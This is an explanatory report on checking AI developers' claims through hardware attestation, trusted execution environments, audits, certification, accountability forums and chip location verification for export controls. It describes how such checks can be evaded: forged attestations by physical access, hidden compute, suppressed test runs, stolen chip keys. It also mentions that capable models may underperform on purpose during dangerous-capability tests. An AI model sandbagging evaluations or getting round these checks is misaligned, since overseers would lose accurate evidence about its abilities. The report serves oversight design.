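# Combining hardware attestation with audits, certification and international oversight of AI

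## What attestation, audit, certification and accountability each mean

Companies that build artificial intelligence make claims about their models that outsiders find hard to check. A developer might announce that it tested a new model for dangerous abilities before release, and that it trained the model with less than a stated number of floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic on a chip. An outsider, such as a customer, an insurer or a foreign government, can check these claims in two ways. It can ask for evidence from the machines through remote attestation, since many modern processors can produce a signed report on their own identity and the software they have loaded. The outsider can also send auditors or inspectors to examine the company's records and its test. Several proposals for governing AI combine the two, because a signed report covers much less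 than the whole claim, and an auditor who works only from the company's own paperwork may miss a lie.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that openness alone would not settle claims of this sort, because companies have good reason to keep many of the relevant details confidential and it takes an expert to interpret them. They also do not want companies to do the checking themselves, because that has worked badly in other industries.

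### How remote attestation works

The usual vocabulary for attestation comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, describes the roles in an attestation and the messages that pass between them. It has only informational status, so it gives engineers a common framework without requiring them to use a particular protocol.

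In the developer's safety test, the server that runs the test is the Attester, which produces evidence about itself. The Verifier appraises that evidence, and the Relying Party acts on the result. If the Relying Party is a regulator who must decide whether to accept the test, the Verifier could be a laboratory that the regulator trusts or the regulator's own technical staff. An Endorser, normally the chip's manufacturer, vouches for the chip's ability to take measurements and sign them. A Reference Value Provider supplies the values that approved software should produce. Manufacturers often fill this role too, but for a safety test it would make more sense to give it to someone who has studied the testing program.

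Writers on AI governance also use "verifier" more loosely, for any party that checks another's claim, and they call the party making the claim the "prover". The RATS Verifier appraises only a machine's evidence, not the rest of the claim.

The exchange runs like this:

1. At the factory, the maker builds a secret key into the chip and issues a certificate for the public key that goes with it. The secret key makes signatures, and anyone who holds the public key can check them. The secret key and its circuitry are the chip's root of trust.
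2. When the server starts, fixed code in the hardware takes a hash of the next program in line before that program runs. A hash is a short number calculated from a file. Changing one character of the file changes the number, and nobody has a practical way to make a different file with the same number. Attestation engineers call the hash a measurement. Each program in turn measures the one after it, from the start-up code through the operating system to the testing program.
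3. The Verifier sends the server a challenge: a random number, or nonce, that nobody could have predicted.
4. The chip signs the measurements together with the challenge, and the server returns the signed report.
5. The Verifier checks the signature, traces the key back to the maker's certificate, confirms that the report contains its own challenge, and compares the measurements with the reference values.
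6. The Relying Party receives the verdict and decides what to do. It might accept the test result, refuse it, or release something that the server needs in order to continue.

Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a manufacturer that stores its machine-learning model encrypted on customers' devices and releases the decryption key only to devices that pass attestation.

In step 2, an earlier layer measures each program before it starts, so the program cannot alter its own record as long as the earlier layer signs the record or stores it out of the program's reach. The root of trust has no earlier layer to measure it, so the Verifier can rely only on the maker's endorsement of it.

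The challenge guards against a developer saving one good report and sending it again after changing the software. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, tested this on one workstation with a software emulation of a Trusted Platform Module, a small security chip that keeps measurements in registers. Sokolov reserved one register for a stand-in for the AI model. An honest report with a fresh challenge passed. When Sokolov put a different value into the model's register, the signature was still valid, but the registers no longer matched the reference. An old report sent in answer to a new challenge failed. So did an attempt to attach a forged outcome to a valid report, because the signed data included a hash of the true outcome. Since the chip was emulated and Sokolov never measured a real model file, the experiment supports the logic of the protocol but doesn't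 test the strength of any hardware.

Including a result in the signature is important for the developer's claim, because a list of loaded programs contains no test score or FLOP count. A program that runs the test or counts the operations has to produce that figure. The chip can then sign the figure together with the measurement of that program.

The developer also claims to have run the test *before release*, and attestation can check this timing only roughly. The nonce shows that the chip signed after the Verifier issued the challenge, and the Verifier knows when the report came back, so the signing happened between those two times. The measurements may be older, since a server can take them at start-up and sign them much later. The software may also change just after the chip signs. Birkholz and colleagues accept this as unavoidable, since a Verifier can only narrow the gap to a length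 it finds tolerable.

Evidence can travel by two routes. In the passport model, the server sends its evidence to the Verifier, gets a signed verdict back, and shows that verdict to any Relying Party that asks. In the background-check model, the server gives its evidence to the Relying Party, which forwards it to a Verifier. The background-check model may therefore expose raw evidence to every Relying Party. That evidence can reveal which version of the firmware a machine runs, which helps an attacker who knows a weakness in that version. A developer that answers to several governments would have reason to prefer the passport model.

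By either route, the regulator has to trust the Verifier, and the Verifier has to trust the chip maker's keys and factories. Sokolov concedes that attestation moves the need for trust rather than removing it. Moving it can still be a gain. Sokolov compares attestation to an aircraft's flight recorder, which investigators can believe because the airline neither built it nor controls its opening. An ordinary software log is more like a logbook written by the crew. The developer's own system signs each entry, so the log can look perfect even if someone has swapped the model or disabled a safety filter. But the comparison holds only while the chip's maker and its operator are separate companies. *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body, notes that this separation makes collusion less likely, and that cloud providers increasingly manufacture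 their own chips.

### Sealed areas inside the processor

Attestation records what a machine loaded, but it does not stop the machine's owner from reading or altering the program's memory afterwards. The owner may be the developer whose claim the regulator wants to check. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a sealed area of a processor meant to keep the owner out.

The Confidential Computing Consortium is an industry group of hardware vendors, cloud providers and software developers. Its *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) defines a trusted execution environment (TEE) as an area where unauthorized parties cannot view data while the processor works on it, change that data, or change the code. Unauthorized parties include the operating system, the administrators and the owner of the hardware, even one with physical access. Confidential computing is the commercial use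 of TEEs. Companies have long encrypted data in storage and data crossing a network, and a TEE extends the protection to data in use. The consortium requires that a TEE be rooted in hardware and open to attestation, so that a customer can check it before sending anything into it.

Hardware is required because whoever controls a lower layer of a computer system can usually get round the protections in the layers above. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, describes the aim as shrinking the set of components that a user has to trust. The user must still trust the software inside the sealed area and the hardware beneath it, but no longer has to trust the start-up firmware, the host's operating system or the hypervisor (the program that divides one machine among several customers). In AI, most of the work happens on accelerators, the specialised chips to which the main processor passes its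 data. The Trusted Computing Group therefore wants the protection to cover the whole path between processor and accelerator, and reports that new accelerators have begun to support this.

Running the safety test inside a TEE would give a regulator evidence that nobody altered the testing program or the model partway through. The strength of that evidence depends on the attacker. The Consortium aims to make a break-in by the owner uneconomic, but the protection it describes does not cover prolonged invasive work on the chip or tampering during manufacture. It adds that a state may weigh such costs differently from an ordinary criminal. This matters a good deal when the prover is a government.

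### Audit, certification, accreditation and accountability

An audit, unlike the mechanisms described above, requires someone to form an opinion about the developer. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the shared vocabulary of two international standards organisations, defines an audit as a process of gathering information about something and evaluating it objectively to determine how far it fulfils specified requirements. Someone must set those requirements before the audit begins. For example, an auditor cannot audit a developer's statement that it "tested the model" until someone has written down which abilities the test had to cover, how hard the testers had to try, and what result would count as a failure.

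Brundage and colleagues divide the work of AI auditors into verification and evaluation, which correspond to the two halves of the claim. *Verification* checks whether a specific statement is true, and their own example is a figure for training compute. *Evaluation* measures or analyses the properties of a system or of the organisation that runs it, as the safety half of the claim requires. An auditor checking the compute figure might ask for records of how the company allocated its chips and then interview the staff who ran the training. For the safety test, the auditor would want access to the model and to the people who decided that the result was good enough. Because audits differ widely in how far they rely on the company's word, Brundage and colleagues grade them on four levels.

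The ISO/IEC vocabulary also classifies examinations by who performs them. A first-party examination is done by the developer, a second-party one by somebody with an interest as a user, and a third-party one by somebody independent of both. A consultant whom the developer hires and controls still counts as first-party. Regulators who protect consumers count as second-party because they represent the users' interest. Brundage and colleagues reserve the term "frontier AI auditing" for examinations by third parties with deep access to information that the company does not publish.

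An audit produces findings, which may be bad, whereas a certificate is issued only if somebody has concluded that the requirements are met. In ISO/IEC terminology, certification is a third party's formal statement that the requirements are met, and a developer's own statement is a declaration. ISO/IEC calls issuing any such statement "attestation", but below that word always means the signed report from a device. The issuing body can suspend or withdraw a certificate when the requirements are no longer met. A certificate does not itself give a legal guarantee. For a developer's claim, it would amount to a statement such as "model X meets testing standard Y", which a customer could use without reading the audit behind it.

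Customers can use accreditation to judge a certifier. Accreditation is a formal finding that an auditor or certifier is competent, impartial and consistent in a particular kind of work. It does not cover the developer's model. Brundage and colleagues worry that developers, who today grant access through private contracts, can influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and whether anyone publishes it. They therefore call for an accreditation programme for AI auditors and for an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the firms that audit American listed companies. Such a body could bar auditors who approve whatever their clients submit.

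Accountability is the loosest of these terms in ordinary use. Later writers on AI have adopted the definition that Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, gave in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). He defines it as a relation between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or a supervisory agency. The actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on language models, adds the standards by which the forum judges and holds that the relation fails if any element is missing. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, reduces accountability to whether the forum can request information, discuss it and impose a sanction.

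On this definition, the developer could publish every test result and still not be accountable to anyone, because there may be no forum to use that information. Bovens also rejects the view that explanation and debate are enough without sanctions, because the possibility of consequences separates being held to account from volunteering information. The forum need not impose the consequences itself. National audit offices usually expose waste and leave parliament to act, and an AI auditor could similarly leave action to a regulator.

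It is harder to say whether voluntary audits count as accountability. Bovens allows that an actor may impose the duty to explain on itself, and gives voluntary audits as an example. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (2021) sets a stricter test. Safety checks and quality controls may be good business practice, but under this test they count as accountability only if somebody is entitled to the information and some mechanism for sanctions exists. The stricter test suits the developer's claim better, because a company that can cancel its audit after seeing the draft has given outsiders some information but no power over its conduct.

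### The questions between a signature and a kept rule

Suppose a law or treaty now applies to the claim. It forbids a developer to release a model without a safety test or to train one with more than the stated amount of computing. Someone who receives a valid signed report from the developer's servers must still answer seven questions before concluding that the developer followed the rule.

| Question | Can a signature answer it? | What people have to do |
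| --- | --- | --- |
| Is the chip genuine? | Yes, if the maker has guarded its keys | Judge the maker and its factories |
| Which code did the machine load? | Yes, for everything that the machine measures | Decide what the machine must measure |
| Does that code do what the developer says? | No | Examine the code and record its hash |
| Was the tested model the right one? | Partly, if the machines measure the model file | Decide which changes call for a new test |
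| Was the test a good one? | No | Evaluate the test and the organisation behind it |
| Did the developer leave anything undeclared? | No | Look for other machines, models and records |
| What follows from a breach? | No | Hear the explanation, judge and impose consequences |

A maker's endorsement may cover every device it makes, so it can show that a chip is genuine without identifying the particular chip. Birkholz and colleagues think this is good enough for some purposes, but not as the only test where somebody wants to admit particular devices and keep out others that are just as sound. Their example is a company that wants only its own laptops on its network, not every healthy laptop of a certain brand. A regulator would likewise need the identities of the particular chips in the developer's data centre, so somebody has to draw up the list and check it.

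A hash identifies a program exactly but does not show what the program does. The Trusted Computing Group says that a hash is meaningful only when it is tied to something like an audit, and it suggests two ways to make this affordable. All customers could rely on a single trusted audit of each program, or the deployed programs could be published along with a log that nobody can rewrite undetected. The log prevents an operator from installing a malicious version and later concealing it, though it does not guarantee that anyone has read the code. The Group's hardest case is a government that compels a cloud provider to install a compromised program. The chip would correctly report that program's hash, and a customer who had only the hash could not tell that the program was compromised.

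Attestation can show whether the developer tested the right model only if the machine measures the model file. Attestation often covers only a machine's start-up software, and Sokolov notes that not all deployments measure the model as well. If they did, a regulator could compare the hash from the testing server with the hash from the servers that answer the public. A match would confirm that those servers run the tested model. The regulator would learn little from a mismatch, because developers keep adjusting their models, and a trivial correction changes the hash just as removing a safeguard does. Repeating the test would not easily resolve the question, because many models pick their words partly at random and may answer the same question differently on a second run. Even with the randomness fixed, small differences in how chips round their arithmetic can change the result.

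People must still judge whether a test is good, because a sealed and perfectly attested server will run a weak set of questions as accurately as a demanding one. Brundage and colleagues expect that more capable systems may become more likely to underperform on purpose. If so, a low score for dangerous abilities could come from a model that has them. They also think that even a rigorous test of one model cannot support a conclusion about safety by itself. Risk arises from the combination of the software, the hardware and how the company makes decisions, and a model can do harm inside the company before its release. An audit's conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks, so they want each one to come with the conditions under which it remains valid.

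An attestation covers only the machines that answer the challenge. If the developer did half of the training at an undisclosed second data centre, the first centre's signatures would be valid and its FLOP count correct, but the total would be false. Proposals for agreements between states therefore treat declared and undeclared computing as separate problems. The safety half of the claim can also mislead by omission, because a developer can run ten tests and submit only the most flattering. An auditor with access to purchase records and staff has some chance of noticing either omission, and an employee could also disclose it.

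The Trusted Computing Group observes that a Verifier has no effect on security if nobody looks at its verdicts. Somebody must be able to grant or withhold something in response, such as a licence, a decryption key or permission to release. Automatic punishment would be unwise, however, because a faulty signal can condemn a rack of machines worth millions. A measurement may differ from its reference value because someone secretly changed the model, or because nobody added a routine update to the list of approved software. The signed report looks the same in both cases, so somebody needs the right to question the developer and insist on an answer.

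## Running a safety test inside sealed hardware

A developer that lets outsiders test its model risks someone copying the weights, the numbers that training produced, and running the model without the developer. The auditor also needs to keep its test questions secret, because a developer that saw them in advance could train the model to pass. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) propose running the test inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), so that neither party sees the other's data. They also want people who use the model later to be able to check that it is the one that was tested.

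### The protocol

The developer supplies the model, and the auditor supplies the test code and data after agreeing on both with a regulator. The machine may belong to someone else, such as a cloud company. The software that starts the trusted execution environment (TEE) is public, so anyone can rebuild it and compute the hash that a genuine TEE should report.

The test runs like this:

1. The TEE starts from the public software and creates a fresh pair of keys. The hardware signs a report containing the hash of that software and the TEE's public key.
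2. The developer and the auditor each check the report. If it is in order, the developer encrypts the model with a key that only this TEE can recover, and the auditor does the same with the test. The machine's operator handles only encrypted files.
3. The TEE decrypts the files and takes their hashes. It runs the test in a sandbox, a walled-off compartment, so that hostile code hidden in the model or the test cannot tamper with the hashes.
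4. The test code produces a single overall score. The hardware signs a report that ties the score to the hash of the model and the hash of the test.
5. The TEE publishes the score and the report in a public log and shuts down.

The paper's pseudocode needs correcting before anyone builds this. It signs only the two hashes and publishes the score beside them, but in the paper's text, the signature also covers the score. If a programmer followed the pseudocode literally, an attacker could put a different score next to a valid signature. Sokolov's experiment blocked that forgery by including the outcome in the signed data, and the same fix would work here.

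To deploy the model, the developer loads it into another TEE, which has already fetched the test report from the log. This TEE hashes the model and shuts down if the hash doesn't match the one in the report. The user's software checks the TEE's own signed report before sending an encrypted prompt. Each answer comes with a signed record that links the model's hash, the prompt, the answer and the test score. Someone who received a dangerous answer could take that record to the regulator as evidence that the test had missed something.

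If a model is too large for the testing TEE, an optional first step is to make a smaller copy. A TEE quantizes the model, rounding its weights so that they take up less memory, and publishes a report linking the copy's hash to the original's. The developer can then test the copy and serve the original. Schnabl and colleagues treat the test of the copy as a valid approximation, but it gives a weaker guarantee because users are no longer talking to the model that was tested. The report shows only that the tested copy came from the served model by a known procedure. Experiments are needed to find out whether a dangerous ability survives the rounding.

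### The prototype

Schnabl and colleagues built their prototype on Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of a TEE, which offered ordinary processor cores but no graphics processor (GPU), the usual chip for AI work. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta with 8 billion weights, and rounded each weight to 4 bits. They gave it 500 prompts from each of the public benchmarks MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects), XSum (news articles to summarize), and ToxicChat (messages from chatbot users, some trying to provoke an offensive reply). For comparison, they ran the same rounded model outside a TEE and a 16-bit version on a GPU.

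| | TEE, 4 cores | No TEE, 4 cores | No TEE, GPU, 16-bit model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tokens (word fragments) per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers on MMLU | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity of summaries to a reference | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Toxic answers on ToxicChat | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The TEE reduced speed by about a tenth and doubled the price, because Amazon's customers have to rent a larger machine to get four sealed cores. Running without a GPU added far more time and expense. At these speeds, 100,000 tokens take about fifteen hours in the TEE and about eight minutes on the GPU. By the paper's prices, the sealed test cost about 48 times as much as the GPU run. The paper gives this ratio as 21.7, but that figure is for the processor without a TEE.

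The sealing doesn't seem to cause the loss of accuracy. A third unsealed run, on eight cores, scored 48.6% on MMLU, so the TEE's result lies between those of two ordinary machines. Schnabl and colleagues attribute these small differences to randomness in how the model picks its words, and the gap with the GPU run to rounding and a shorter limit on the text the model could take in. Part of the low score also came from answers that the scoring program could not read. Leaving these out raised the TEE's score from 51.4% to 57.4%.

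The toxicity results come closest to a safety finding. The rounded model gave 12 toxic answers out of 500 in the TEE, and the 16-bit model gave 13 on the GPU. The similar counts are encouraging for anyone who wants to test a rounded copy and serve the original, but they are small. With sampling error alone, the rounded model's true rate could be anywhere from about 1.4% to 4%. Detecting rarer, more serious failures would take a far larger test, which is hard to run at two tokens a second.

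### Larger models on linked chips

Frontier models need many GPUs working together, which confidential computing now supports. Schnabl and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it did not, and similar statements appear in other papers from that period.

On the H100 and H200, an earlier generation of AI chips, NVIDIA offered a mode that placed eight GPUs inside one confidential machine but did not encrypt the links between them. Release notes from August 2025 for the next generation, the B200, list support for confidential mode with only one GPU per machine. Corvex (2026), a cloud company, announced in March that it had put B200 systems with encrypted links into production. By July, NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* listed up to eight linked B200 or B300 GPUs with encryption between them. At the end of November 2026, NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* included the multi-GPU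 B200 among its tested configurations, provided that all the GPUs in a server belong to a single confidential machine. For its newest system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, NVIDIA claims one sealed domain across 72 GPUs and 36 main processors. VentureBeat calls it the first platform to do this for a whole rack.

Companies with an interest in the technology made all three of the available sets of speed measurements, and the results differ a good deal:

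- Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found a loss of 1–3% when running models on B200s with well-chosen settings. Standard software without those settings lost 30–40%, and training on eight GPUs lost 10–13%.
- Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, measured losses of 13–27% on the B300. Changing one scheduling option recovered more than half of the loss in their main test.
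- NVIDIA advertises up to 98% of normal speed, and its own table shows losses between 1% and 7.5%.

The figures vary because calculations inside the GPU run at nearly full speed, but data and commands are delayed when they cross the encrypted connection between the GPU and the main processor. Software that makes many small transfers across this connection therefore slows down most. Even the worst of these figures, a 40% loss of speed, is tolerable for a safety test, which would take about two-thirds longer. NVIDIA ran a model with 397 billion weights in this way, as did Asad and Grunseid. That is about fifty times as many weights as the Llama model in the prototype has.

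The serving half of the protocol also has a commercial counterpart. Apple is extending Private Cloud Compute, its service for AI requests from Apple devices, to confidential GPUs in Google's cloud. NVIDIA says its technology lets a system verify the server before sending it any private data. Apple wants to protect its users' privacy, so the arrangement needs no test score, but a regulator who wanted to add one could build on this arrangement.

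Two gaps remain for a regulator. Yin and Wang found that a customer could check each GPU but had to trust the operator about the control software that connects the GPUs and the routing tables that determine where traffic between them can go. The measurements also cover only a single server. Asad and Grunseid did not test traffic between servers, which they expect to be harder to protect. A safety test fits on one server, whereas training a frontier model takes a great many. So a developer could plausibly offer a safety test of a large model inside sealed hardware today, but these results do little to show that sealed hardware could count the FLOP in a whole training run.

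### What the score establishes

If everything works, the signed report establishes that a particular piece of code gave a particular score on a particular model. A regulator may learn little from that score about whether the model is dangerous. None of the prototype's three benchmarks measures whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network, so a model could do well on all three and still be able to help with both. A second, much smaller model decided which answers counted as toxic, and the hardware would sign the resulting score even if some of those classifications were wrong.

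Schnabl and colleagues chose these benchmarks to show that the method works, and a regulator could load a more demanding test. But everything the auditor wants to ask must be in the code and data before the test begins, so the format suits an automated questionnaire better than a week of probing by an expert who changes approach after each answer.

Publishing only a single score protects the weights and the questions, but it hides the individual answers. On MMLU, six percentage points depended on whether the scoring program could read the reply. In a test for dangerous knowledge, a low score might mean that the model didn't know the answer, refused to give it, wrote it in the wrong format or underperformed on purpose, and the auditor can't tell which from the total. The test code could send the auditor an encrypted transcript, but that may reveal things about the model that the developer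 wanted to keep secret, so the auditor and developer would have to negotiate how much to disclose.

The model may also behave differently in use than in the test. Companies usually add standing instructions and filters to a model, and often give it tools such as a web browser. The prototype ran the model without these additions, turned down its randomness, and skipped prompts that were too long. A regulator could require the testing and serving TEEs to use the same software and settings, and the hardware could confirm that they match. That would remove one source of difference, but users would still ask questions that were not on the test list. The confirmation would also apply only to people whose requests go through the serving TEE, and the developer's staff might be running the same weights on another machine with every safeguard off.

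### Who chooses the test and keeps the registry

The regulator must have final approval of the test, because a developer would prefer an easy one, and so might an auditor who hopes to be hired again. In the design by Schnabl and colleagues, the auditor and the regulator agree on the code and data. The questions stay secret, so outsiders can use the published hash to check whether two models took the same test, but not whether the test was any good. Only the auditor and the regulator have read it, so the regulator needs staff who can tell a weak test from a strong one. Those staff would also have to set the pass mark and retire any test whose questions had leaked.

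The paper describes the registry as public without saying who should run it. The developer is the wrong choice, since it could leave out its failures. The regulator or an independent public body could run the registry, with others holding copies so that it cannot secretly change the records. In a treaty between states, each side would want its own copy. Somebody also has to maintain the list of approved TEE software and remove versions in which researchers have found a weakness. It would make sense for the same body to do this, since a user who looks up a score also needs to know whether the TEE software used in the test is still approved.

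A registry can record only what reaches it, so whoever runs the machine can keep out a bad result by shutting the machine down during the test. Schnabl and colleagues exclude such attacks from their analysis, and NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* likewise excludes attacks on availability from what its sealed containers cover. The protocol does allow a partial remedy, because the auditor has to upload the test afresh for every run and therefore knows how many runs began. If the auditor were required to report that number, the regulator could ask about any run without a published score.

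According to the paper's policy brief, the arrangement would also shift the cost of testing from regulators, who are short of money, to developers. This seems right for computing costs, but regulators would still have to pay people who can write and judge the tests.

### When the developer owns the machine

The prototype ran on a machine owned by Amazon, which also designed its TEE. Everyone involved therefore had to trust Amazon, though Amazon was not the company whose model was being tested. A large developer will often have its own data centres and prefer to run the test there, but commercial products don't treat the developer as a threat. NVIDIA sells a configuration called Confidential Bare-Metal in which an AI lab operates and verifies the environment itself and keeps the infrastructure provider out. This does not give regulators the protection they need from the lab.

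In 2025, researchers used cheap equipment and physical access to the machine to forge attestations on current server hardware. The attacks affected the latest protections from all three leading chipmakers (Schneier, 2025, *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*).

Intel replied that such physical attacks fall outside the protection it offers, as it had stated in 2021. It did not plan to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws. Intel repeated that position when *TEE.fail* (2025) extended the researchers' work to its newer processors. Schneier, a writer on computer security, objects that physical access is exactly the threat these products are supposed to protect against.

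Intel's position is reasonable for most of its customers. A hospital that rents a server from a large cloud company mainly worries about network intruders, and the company's guards and reputation offer some protection against other attackers. Schneier's objection carries more weight between rivals, because the party being tested controls the building, can work on the machine unobserved for months, and gains directly from a false pass. If it tampered with the machine, the other side would still receive a report that passes every check in the protocol.

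A developer that could open the sealed area could tamper with the test and also read the auditor's questions. It could then train its next model on those questions, which would spoil the test for every later use. Moving the test to the auditor's premises would instead put the developer's weights at risk. If the developer and the auditor came from rival states, neither would have much reason to put its secrets into a machine that the other controls.

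Schnabl and colleagues wrote before these findings appeared. Their design is meant to resist physical attackers, among others, and relies on the TEE's encrypted memory to keep them out, which is no longer a safe assumption on the affected chips. They also suggest running the same test on TEEs from several makers so that each party can choose which report to believe, but concede that one broken TEE would then be enough to leak the model or the questions. Since the findings affect all three leading makers, an owner who could defeat one machine might well defeat the others, so the extra reports would add less assurance than they appear to.

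Unless the hardware was designed from the start to resist a hostile owner, the remaining option is to guard the machine. Intel advises anyone who relies on an attestation to find out how well the platform is physically protected, and says owners can show which platforms they control by identifying the certificates they hold. For a single test, the two sides could manage this by agreeing on one server, keeping it in a room that neither can enter alone, and destroying its storage afterwards. The servers that handle public requests are much harder to guard, because they run all year and there may be thousands of them. A certificate can link each of these servers to an owner, but the verifier would still have to find out where the server is.

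## Proving where an AI chip is

The United States government already has a reason to check where servers are, because it bars companies from selling their most advanced AI chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces the ban, has trouble tracking a chip once it has left the country. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) observes that export controls rely on an ability to detect diversion through third countries, which the controls themselves do not provide.

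Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, describes smugglers' usual route in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company or distributor in a country such as Malaysia imports the chips legally, and someone then relabels and ships them to China, sometimes 10,000 at a time. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion, but in December 2026 he told a Senate committee that he believed smugglers were taking computers with NVIDIA chips into China, as Mollman reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026).

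BIS can send inspectors, but smugglers can fool them. American prosecutors allege that three men connected with Super Micro, a server manufacturer, set out dummy servers to replace real ones that had already gone to China. The dummies carried the maker's labels and serial-number stickers, and one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) conclude in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that inspectors should test whether the equipment works. They also suggest confirming the serial numbers by having powered-on chips attest to their identity, which a dummy could not do. A verifier that also times the chip's response can learn something about where the chip is without visiting.

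### What a fast reply proves

The method adds a clock to the challenge and signed reply of ordinary attestation. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, challenges the chip and measures how long the round trip takes. No signal travels faster than light, so the time limits how far away the chip can be. The greatest possible distance is the signal's speed multiplied by the round-trip time, divided by two because the signal has to go there and back. For a round trip of 12 milliseconds:

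- At the speed of light, the limit is 300,000 km/s × 0.012 s ÷ 2 = 1,800 km.
- At the speed of signals in optical fibre, roughly two-thirds as fast, it is 200,000 km/s × 0.012 s ÷ 2 = 1,200 km.

If the landmark is in Singapore, both limits rule out mainland China, which is more than 2,000 km away. Only the lower limit rules out Bangkok, which is about 1,400 km away. But the lower limit holds only if the signal travelled by fibre all the way, and radio signals travel through air at nearly the speed of light. A regulator who expects a well-equipped opponent should therefore use the higher limit.

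A slow reply proves much less than a fast one. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes the round-trip time as one-sided evidence, because the chip's owner can delay a reply but cannot make the signal travel faster than light. A reply that takes 60 milliseconds might come from China, or from a Malaysian data centre with a congested connection. The owner can resolve this doubt only with a fast reply, which requires an honest landmark nearby.

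Delay measurements locate a chip only to within 10 to 1,000 km, while satellite positioning is accurate to within a few metres in good conditions. But IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, which set out the delay-based proposal in 2024, notes that equipment costing about $200 can fake a GPS signal, and that the real signal may not reach inside a data centre. Delay measurements are often precise enough for export control, since the regulator mainly wants to know which country the chip is in.

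Several landmarks can narrow the area, because the chip must lie within reach of all of them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests also using past measurements from each landmark to estimate the chip's most probable location. This is more precise but makes cheating easier. An owner could lease dark fibre, cable that carries nobody else's traffic, and avoid the queues and detours that slowed the earlier measurements. The chip would then seem closer to the landmark than it was, although the limit set by the speed of light would still hold.

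### Stolen keys and missing chips

The timing is useful only if the right chip sent the reply. A smuggler could leave a small computer in Malaysia to answer for a chip in China. If that computer forwarded the challenge to the chip, the extra distance would show up in the delay. But if it held a copy of the chip's secret key, it could sign the reply itself and pass the check. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that an attacker with laboratory equipment and physical access might extract such a key. A smuggler has physical access to the chip, as does a developer testing its own model.

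Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by tiny manufacturing differences. Their program makes different parts of the chip race to update a shared counter, and the order in which they finish forms a fingerprint. In a test on 24 rented NVIDIA H200s, a single run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time, and taking the better match from two runs raised this to 100%. Tee and Happel do not yet know whether the method would work for many thousands of chips, or whether a fingerprint would stay the same after transport and changes in temperature.

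The fingerprint also takes about 2.9 seconds to compute, far longer than a delay of 12 milliseconds. An attacker who made the program run 1% faster would gain 29 milliseconds, enough to hide a move of more than 4,000 km if signals travel at the speed of light. Tee and Happel acknowledge that an owner might speed up the program, for example by overclocking the chip. The fingerprint can help show which chip replied, but it is a poor basis for measuring distance until someone solves this problem.

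IAPS accepts that a capable opponent could defeat delay-based checks. It argues that the checks would still deter most smugglers, especially if regulators also kept a central registry of chips, because faking the location of many chips would be difficult and expensive. This seems reasonable for a trading company that wants to resell a few thousand chips at a profit. The checks give much less assurance against a state, which could afford the laboratory and might also gain control of a landmark and falsify its measurements.

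A simpler weakness, which Avellar and Grunewald point out, is that the method starts to work only once someone has installed the chips and connected them to a network, and much smuggling happens before then, in transit. BIS would receive no reply from a stolen shipment. To notice that, it would need a registry of the chips that should have reported by a certain date, which makes the registry as important as the timing.

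Avellar and Grunewald would use delay checks as a continuous first screen and follow up anything suspicious with a video inspection or a visit. They also propose that BIS pick serial numbers at random and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate. They don't expect this to burden data centres much, since one study of 1,056 NVIDIA chips found that operators already replaced about 0.45% of them a year. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) similarly rated location checks together with physical inspection as the most feasible combination, according to *5G CATS* (2026), which describes a device for enforcing limits on a chip's location.

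### Trials and costs

Researchers have built a rudimentary location check for NVIDIA's H100, using servers rented from Google as landmarks. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates* reports a test on rented chips that relied on physical fingerprints because the chips offered no signed attestation. The test located a B200 to within 79 km and an older V100 to within 298 km. The V100 result was worse because the nearest honest landmark was farther away. CSET puts the accuracy of location checks at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

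Any of these results would be accurate enough to distinguish a chip in Malaysia from one in China. An error of 298 km would be too large to rule out China for a chip in Hanoi, which is less than 200 km from the Chinese border, so the landmarks need to be densest around China. None of the results would show that a chip had moved to another building in the same city.

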